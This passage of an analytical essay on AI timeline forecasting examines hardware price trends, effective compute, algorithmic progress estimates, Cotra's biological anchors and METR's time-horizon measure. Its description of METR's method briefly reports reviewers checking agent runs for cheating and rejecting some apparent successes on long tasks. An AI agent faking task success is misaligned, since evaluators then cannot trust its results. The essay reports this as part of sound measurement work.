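An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. If the true growth rate is 10% lower than the measured one on a logarithmic scale, the wait is 11% longer than forecast. At a measured growth rate of 1.4-fold per year, that adds 1.5 years if the threshold is two orders of magnitude away and 9 years if it is twelve.

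An error in the newest data can cause both problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models. He put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far below.

Suppose outside estimates for the latest models are three times too high, while those from six years earlier are right. A forecaster who measures growth from the first and last points gets 0.70 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.62, and also places the starting point of the forecast about half an order of magnitude too high. If the threshold seems to be three orders of magnitude away, the forecaster predicts a wait of 4.3 years instead of the correct 5.6.

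### Splices in long and short series

Forecasters who know today's prices need only the growth rate from a long series, so a faulty splice in the distant past hurts them only through the slope. For a threefold error, like the disagreements in Nordhaus's early data, the change in the average growth rate is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, divided by the length of the series:

| Period | Change from a threefold error at one end (percentage points a year) | Measured logarithmic growth rate |
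|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1850–2006 | 0.7 | 19.1% |
| Nordhaus, 1850–1940 | 1.2 | 0.6% (his trend to 1945) |
| Epoch AI's GPU trend, 2006–2021 | 7.3 | 28% |
| Epoch AI's AI chip trend, 2023–2025 | 40 | 40% |

The error has little effect on a forecast based on all 156 years. At Nordhaus's average rate, computing would take 145 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude, and an error of 0.7 percentage points in that rate would change the forecast by about five years. Using his 1995–2006 rate instead would change it by about 100 years. But for the pre-war period alone, the possible error is twice the trend, so the data are too uncertain to show whether computing was getting cheaper or more expensive.

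The last row is hypothetical, because Epoch AI uses the same unit throughout its chip series, but it shows that an error can greatly distort a short series. A threefold error at one end would be as large as all the growth that Epoch AI measured.

Fitting a line through all the points doesn't necessarily reduce the error. If a splice halfway through the period makes every later point too low, the fitted slope changes by about one and a half times as much as the growth rate calculated from only the first and last points. A splice in the middle of Epoch AI's 12 quarters that made later scores 25% too low, as in the earlier SPEC example, would cut the fitted logarithmic growth rate from 40% to about 25% a year and lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.7.

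### Turning a price error into years

The same division, by the annual rate of decline, converts the standard error of a price forecast into years. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method gives a standard error of 0.79 orders of magnitude for transistor costs 20 years ahead. Those costs fall by 0.217 orders of magnitude a year, so one standard error equals about 3.6 years (0.79 / 0.217).

The range of dates is not quite symmetrical, because the forecast for year 24 is less certain than the one for year 17. For a price that the central forecast reaches after 20 years, the method gives these chances that transistors will cost that little:

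- 2% after 14 years
- 16% after 17 years
- 50% after 20 years
- 84% after 24 years
- 98% after about 30 years

This is a very good case for extrapolation, since the transistor series has 38 years of data in one unit and no large break.

### Adding spending and algorithmic progress

Hardware is only one reason that AI companies can train more capable models. They can also spend more on each training run or find algorithms that need less computation. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined these factors in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines. The result is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress:

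effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic gain

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up:

years to the threshold = gap / (spending growth + hardware growth + algorithmic growth)

If hardware alone must close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, a little less than the whole improvement that Nordhaus measured from 1850 to 2006, it takes 82 years at 40% growth a year. Halving the logarithmic growth rate, which lowers annual growth to 18%, doubles the time to 164 years.

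If all three factors together instead give 10-fold growth a year, with hardware still contributing 1.4-fold, the wait falls to 12 years. Halving hardware growth then reduces total growth from 1 order of magnitude a year to 0.927, which adds about one year to the wait. Even if hardware stopped improving, the wait would be 14 years.

Actual growth may be faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows 5-fold a year from higher spending and better hardware combined. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about six-fold each year.

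MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, about threefold a year, with its own figure of 16- to 60-fold. Ho and colleagues studied the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included later stages of training, and followed whichever model reached each level of ability with the least computation. Adding each estimate to the 5-fold growth in computation gives:

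| Yearly algorithmic progress | Source | Wait for 12 orders of magnitude | Extra wait if hardware growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 10.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 8.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 6.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 4.8 years | 0.2 years |

The highest figures are doubtful evidence about progress at the frontier, because matching an ability that another company has already demonstrated may be much easier than producing a new one. Even without those figures, assuming threefold rather than sixfold progress changes the date by about two years, which is four times the effect of halving hardware growth in the sixfold case.

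### How much a century of hardware data matters

If hardware were the only factor, reaching a threshold 12 orders of magnitude away would take about 4,600 years at Nordhaus's slowest growth rate (0.6% a year) and 37 years at his fastest (74.3% a year). Adding current growth in spending and sixfold algorithmic progress shortens these times to 9.2 and 7.4 years. Using the worst-fitting period in the whole history of computing would therefore change the forecast date by less than two years.

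That holds only while the other factors keep growing. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about five and a half years. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that Cotra modelled all three factors as eventually levelling off, and cites two other analyses that found the growth in spending unsustainable.

Suppose the 10-fold yearly growth consists of 0.5 orders of magnitude from spending, 0.35 from algorithms and 0.15 from hardware, and that spending can rise only 1,000-fold. Spending reaches that limit after six years, when half of the 12-order gap remains. Algorithms and hardware then need 12 more years to close it, for a total of 18. With this limit, halving hardware growth delays the date by about three years, compared with about one year if spending could keep growing.

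Long hardware series therefore matter most for forecasts of distant thresholds, which the world would reach only after spending levels off. The choice of historical period also affects these forecasts the most.

### Why the range of dates is skewed

The time needed to close a gap is the gap divided by the growth rate, so lowering the rate by a given amount moves the date more than raising it by the same amount. If growth might be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, a 12-order gap takes 24, 12 or 8 years to close. The slow case is 12 years later than the middle one, but the fast case is only 4 years earlier.

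Epoch AI's chip data give a milder example of this. The central estimate is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. With hardware progress alone, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in 69 years at the central rate, 90 years at the low end of the interval, and 55 years at the high end.

The average date can be misleading with such a lopsided range. If there is any chance that growth stops for good before the threshold, the average wait is infinite. The median is still meaningful as long as the chance of reaching the threshold is above 50%.

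*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra used a single best guess for the growth of each factor, so her final distribution left out the uncertainty in those guesses. It also forecasts slower hardware progress than she did, and concludes that the distribution should be wider and shifted later. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely.

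The commenter is right that if a rate is equally likely to be too high or too low, allowing for that uncertainty doesn't change the median date. It widens the range in both directions, but more on the late side. A later median needs a separate argument, such as the author's case for slower hardware progress.

### When errors are shared

Independent errors in several growth rates partly cancel, but shared errors add up. Suppose total growth is 1 order of magnitude a year and the growth rate of each of the three factors has a standard error of 0.1. The standard error of the total is √3 × 0.1, or 0.17, if the errors are independent, and 0.3 if all three rates are too high or too low together.

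For a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, one standard error either way gives a range of 10 to 15 years if the factors' errors are independent and 9 to 17 years if they are shared. Shared errors move the late end of the range more than the early end, and a recession or a fall in investment would push all the factors toward the late end at once.

Hardware progress plausibly depends on rising spending, but the strength of the link is unclear. A commenter who works in a field related to chip manufacturing pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire yearly output by about 2080. If rising investment in factories has driven hardware progress, holding that investment to a constant share of the economy could stretch the doubling time of price-performance from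 3.5 years to about 20. Another commenter objected that newer factories also produce far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

Algorithmic progress may depend on computing as well, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this with a standard equation from the economics of research. Once growth settles down, it implies:

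algorithmic growth = (λ / β) × growth in computation for experiments

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computation grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast. With 5-fold growth in computation and sixfold algorithmic progress a year, closing the gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 8.1 years. Halving the growth rate of computation extends that to 10.6 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected, but to 16.2 years if it slows down too. Likewise, halving hardware growth alone would delay the forecast date by more than a year, instead of half a year, if algorithmic progress also slowed.

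Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that agents would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay was seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach that threshold falls after spending growth slows.

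The evidence for the model is limited. Within two families of AI models that share the same algorithms but differ in training computation, the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive. They also assumed that computing, rather than the number or speed of researchers, limits algorithmic progress.

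AI systems that do research could break that assumption. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

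If growth in effective compute had also doubled, a 12-year wait would become 6 years. When growth rates change over time, a constant rate measured in the past gives the wrong date, even if it was measured perfectly. A forecaster has to add up each year's growth instead until the total equals the gap.

Some errors offset each other. If outsiders overestimated the computation behind recent Claude models, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress, because those models reached the same ability with less computation than assumed. The two errors partly cancel in a forecast based on effective compute, but not in one that uses a fixed number of FLOP as its threshold.

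### When the threshold is undefined

All of these calculations assume that a definite amount of computation separates today's AI from advanced AI. Cotra's distribution for that amount covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Changing the amount by 20 orders of magnitude moves the forecast date by 20 years if computation grows 10-fold a year, and by 137 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Other measures of progress have a similar problem, including pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at that point. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore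 be on opposite sides of a capability threshold.

Current methods may be unable to produce some abilities, however much computation they use. If advanced AI needs a training method that nobody has invented, the gap in the formula has no definite size, and a better hardware series would not change that.

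## AI timelines based on computing power: forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts based on computing power predict when a certain amount of computing will reach a certain price, and when machines will have human abilities as a result. We can score these two predictions separately. Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates for both.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030, and robots with human intelligence to be common within about 50 years. By 1998 he had raised the brain estimate tenfold and moved his forecast for a matching $1,000 computer to the 2020s. His book *Robot*, from about the same time, forecast that robots' abilities would take longer than the hardware, with general-purpose robots having the minds of lizards by 2010, mice by 2020,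 monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040.

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In 2005 he halved his estimate for the brain, kept both dates and predicted the singularity for 2045.

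Nvidia's RTX 4090, the $1,600 graphics card from 2022, is a convenient check on the hardware forecasts. The last two columns show its peak speed per $1,000, in dollars of the year of each forecast:

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Expected | RTX 4090, 32-bit | RTX 4090, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | By 2030 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | 9 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
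| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | 9 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | 8 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very accurate, even allowing for the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was too high by a factor of 16 when measured with 8-bit numbers and about 130 with 32-bit numbers. If price-performance grows at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, $1,000 will buy the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he forecast between 2029 and 2034.

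The forecasts of ability had almost the opposite results from the hardware forecasts. An RTX 4090 bought in 2022 did not give its owner a humanlike machine, and the general-purpose robots Moravec expected by 2010 did not arrive. He also expected abstract reasoning to come last, but AI systems in 2026 are much better at mathematics and programming than at housework. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could still come true, and it now looks far more plausible than his hardware record would suggest.

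One reason is that AI companies spent far more than $1,000 on computing instead of waiting for a machine at that price to become powerful enough. Most of the computation behind a new model also goes into training it, whereas Moravec's and Kurzweil's thresholds covered only running a mind. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 32,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for a large training run in 2026. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, it would still need more than 300 years.

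### Cotra's 2020 model

Ajeya Cotra's draft report directly estimated the computation needed to train an AI, which is far more than the computation needed to run it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a medium-sized computer that can run GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take tens to hundreds of years to train it.

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of 2020. She made six estimates, or anchors, each based on an analogy with biology. Three begin with the brain:

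1. Estimate the computation the brain uses, and adjust it because artificial systems may be less efficient. This gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. Convert that into a number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. At about 10 FLOP/s for each parameter, the model has 10¹⁵.
3. Use results from existing neural networks to estimate how many data points a model of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the computation needed for each data point.

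The last step depends on the horizon, meaning how long the model must run before it gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word, but a model learning to carry out long plans might have to run much longer. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long horizons.

The other anchors are the computation a person's brain performs during childhood, the computation all animal brains have performed since neurons evolved, and a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For each anchor, Cotra also assumed how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and by how much in total:

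| Anchor | Median training requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Time for algorithms to halve it | Maximum reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

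She weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution. Its median was roughly 12 orders of magnitude above the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

*Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Ajeya Cotra expected the price-performance of computing to double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. In her forecast, spending on a training run could rise by a little over five orders of magnitude, from about $1 million, the cost of the most expensive run in a published paper, to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. Her median date for a transformative model becoming affordable was about 2052.

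Cotra's hardware assumption was a compromise between the recent trend, in which price-performance doubled every three to four years, and an earlier, faster trend that had lasted much longer. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that she gave too much weight to the older trend, and put about an 80% chance on her hardware milestones being too optimistic. So far Cotra has done better than this critic, since Epoch AI's doubling times of 2.5 years for 2006–2021 and 1.7 years since 2023 are as fast as or faster than she assumed.

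### Davidson's revision and Crox's comparison

Cotra's model treated AI progress as the product of human work and money. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added a contribution from AI itself. In his model, AI systems gradually take over economic tasks, including chip design and AI research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

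Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take ten years. In Davidson's model, however, AI goes from doing 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years because automation and a surge of investment speed up further progress, as an earlier Astral Codex Ten article explained.

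In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and threefold algorithmic progress. The use of 3.6 for expected growth as well is probably a mistake, because Crox put the growth in Davidson's original settings at about 2.5-fold.

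The choice makes a large difference to the size of the error. At constant growth, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes as follows:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 30 years |
| 3.6-fold | Astral Codex Ten's figure for the forecasts | 22 years |
| 4.7-fold | Measured growth in computation, but algorithms improving 30% a year | 18 years |
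| 10.7-fold | Measured growth in both | 12 years |

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. The forecasts put it near 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 200%. Correcting that figure alone shortens the wait from 18 years to 12. But if the forecasts' original total growth was 2.5-fold a year, algorithms explain only a little over half of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from physical computation, which also grew faster than Davidson's settings implied, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

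The retrospective also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers account for only about half of the change. They moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then assumed that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP and brought the date forward to 2028. After he allowed for slower growth in spending, his scenarios averaged 2030.

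The 2.5% figure was a judgement, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His most aggressive scenario used 10% and had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

None of this shows that 2030 is right. Nobody has yet built the AI that Cotra and Davidson were trying to date, so although we can check Cotra's inputs against data, we can compare her final date only with other people's opinions. When Astral Codex Ten calls her date 20 years too late, the comparison is with current forecasters. They have seen the same data as Crox, so their agreement with his 2030 date is a weak test of it.

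### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. They took six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On this trend, the computation needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

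Cotra then lowered this rate from 68% a year to 22–41%. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems at once, such as vision and movement. These reasons were sensible, but she said that readers might well want to adjust in the other direction.

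The low figure had two causes, the adjustment and a slower growth rate. Even without the adjustment, growth of 68% a year is less than half as fast as threefold growth a year on a logarithmic scale.

Astral Codex Ten's explanation, that image classification was an easy task where researchers had already found most of the improvements, can't be complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found a halving every nine months, or 2.5-fold progress a year. The study's 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, so plausible estimates for the same task range from 8-fold progress a year down to about 1.4-fold, the fastest rate Cotra used.

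Her limits on total algorithmic progress may have been a bigger mistake than her growth rates. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped improvement at 1,000-fold by 2100. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would reach that cap in just over six years. If gains in language models carry over to transformative AI, algorithms have already made almost all the progress she allowed for the century, and a forecaster who corrected only the growth rate would predict that progress stops in about 2026.

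### Three criticisms of Cotra

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to AI that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent. For example, nobody could have built a working aeroplane in 1900 by spending more, but by 1920 many people could build one. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

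Cotra's defenders replied that her report did discuss new approaches. Astral Codex Ten adds that, as of 2026, no new approach has caused a break and progress has mostly followed the measured trends. This is decent evidence for Cotra's framework, but Yudkowsky was still right about the direction of her error.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky also objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters may be choosing a date by intuition and then looking for parameters to match. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be true, but if changing the inputs can move the forecast by 20 years, most of the evidence for the forecast comes from the inputs.

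Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors were less of a problem than they look, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. It leaves open whether this was due to good design or luck.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. This is largely correct under Cotra's own limits on spending and algorithmic progress. Spending could contribute about five orders of magnitude and algorithms three for the medium-horizon anchor, so without cheaper hardware the two could never close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

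Actual progress has depended much less on hardware than Cotra's model did, so Nostalgebraist focused on the wrong parameter. But he also mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. The best prediction any of the critics made was his broader point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also objected to Cotra's fixed growth rates. He wanted distributions that could change over time. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. Her published distribution assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

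Distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. Cotra's evidence, from image classifiers and several older areas of computing, gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, or at most 1.9-fold progress a year. A careful distribution built from those studies would have put little weight on threefold annual progress and almost none on sixfold. Cotra did update quickly, though, and by 2022 had moved her median to 2040.

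### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates have risen since 2020, but they measure different things:

| Quantity | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Training image classifiers to AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Training image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| First stage of training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
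| Training computation for a fixed level of general ability, Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | About 6-fold |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many models and tests on one scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. This is another form of splicing, with many links between tests instead of a single shared machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure and fourfold growth in computation, which together give 24-fold growth, but it uses a deliberately conservative tenfold figure for effective compute.

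A commenter pointed out that MIRI's much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. Almost any later model therefore looks far more efficient by comparison.

Algorithmic progress may not be a separate factor from computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounted for 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had found for language models between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2,700-fold of that came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The remaining 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year over 11 years, did not depend on scale.

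Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that moves from the smaller run to the larger one gets most of the benefit without inventing anything more. If it stopped increasing its computation, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too. This would also help explain why measured progress was so slow in a test at AlexNet's scale, which is tiny by modern standards.

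### Anthropic's disclosure and compute-based scoring

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. This fits McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than outsiders had assumed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic had made a similar correction before, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

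Kaplan's data also show that estimates based on pretraining can miss gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, so a study that measured algorithmic progress by pretraining loss would have found almost none between these models. Conversely, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

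Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. Also, only "most" of that year's Claude models were reported to have used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training, so the largest may have used more.

Part of the discrepancy may also come from the number format in which operations are counted. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training computation, revised his figure for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 8-bit numbers, but now thinks Anthropic probably did about a quarter as many operations, with 16-bit numbers. Because the chips handle 16-bit numbers about half as fast, his hardware estimate only halved, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

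For scoring Cotra, errors of this size are minor compared with the doubt over algorithms. Her anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a 2026 training run has to be converted before we can compare the two. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Yearly algorithmic progress since 2020 | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Compared with Cotra's anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ | Below all six medians |
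| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | Seven times the childhood anchor |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | About half the short-horizon anchor |

The choice of algorithmic rate moves each result by four orders of magnitude, while a threefold overestimate of the computation by outsiders would move it by half an order of magnitude. If the algorithmic rate is threefold or higher, AI companies have passed the childhood anchor without automating the economy, which is modest evidence that the anchor was too low. At Cotra's original rate, they have not yet used enough computation to test any of her anchors.

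The conversion also assumes that an algorithm saves the same share of computation at every scale. If most of the savings appear only in large training runs, a 2026 model's equivalent in 2020 FLOP depends on the size of run at which we compare the old and new algorithms.

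## AI timelines based on recent capability trends

Cotra's model depended on how much computation advanced AI requires, which nobody could measure. Many newer forecasts avoid estimating this and instead extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. Their data cover only a few years, because the earliest language models worth testing date from about 2019.

To extrapolate capability trends, forecasters need a scale without a ceiling, because scores on a single test stop at 100%. The two best-known scales of this kind are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

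### How the time horizon works

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and were the first to report its seven-month doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as:

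chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)ᵏ)

Here k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which implies a k of about 0.86. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then have these chances:

- 80-hour task: 36%
- 40-hour task: 50%
- 8-hour task: 80%
- 12-minute task: 99%

The last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

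The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks, new growth rates

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. It re-estimated scores for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones. For the full trend, it spliced the new scores onto the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

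| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (spliced) | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimated horizon of the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. So the measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rose from 26-fold to 61-fold, though neither model had changed. The choice of period matters even more than the choice of tasks, as it did for hardware.

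Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. In his reanalysis of the 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably exaggerates their progress in those years. But the distortion can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, a doubling roughly every 100 days.

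Errors in the human timings mostly affect the level of the series. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

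The expanded suite was soon nearly saturated too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. It also reports that METR's fit as of October 2026 has time horizons doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

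METR released another update in November with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

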